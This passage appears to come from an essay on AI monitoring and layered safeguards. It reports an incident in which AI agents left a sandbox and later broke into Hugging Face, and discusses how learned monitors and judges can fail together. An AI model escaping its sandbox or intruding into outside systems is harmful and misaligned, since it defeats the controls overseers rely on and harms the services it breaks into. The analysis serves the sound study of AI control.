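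OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the break-in and already knew what the attack looked like.

Much of this monitoring consists of learned components: probes, models that review reasoning and tool use, and AI agents that investigate suspicious activity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Yang's judges failed together even when they came from different companies, so there is little reason to assume that models from one company will fail independently. A sandbox with no internet connection is not a learned component, but if models also design and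 test it, it may have flaws that the monitoring models also miss.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at harm as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Records of such attempts could help measure how often layers fail together, if developers run every layer on every attempt. If the sandbox blocks an attempt and nobody checks whether the monitor would have noticed it, developers can't learn from that attempt what would have happened without the sandbox.
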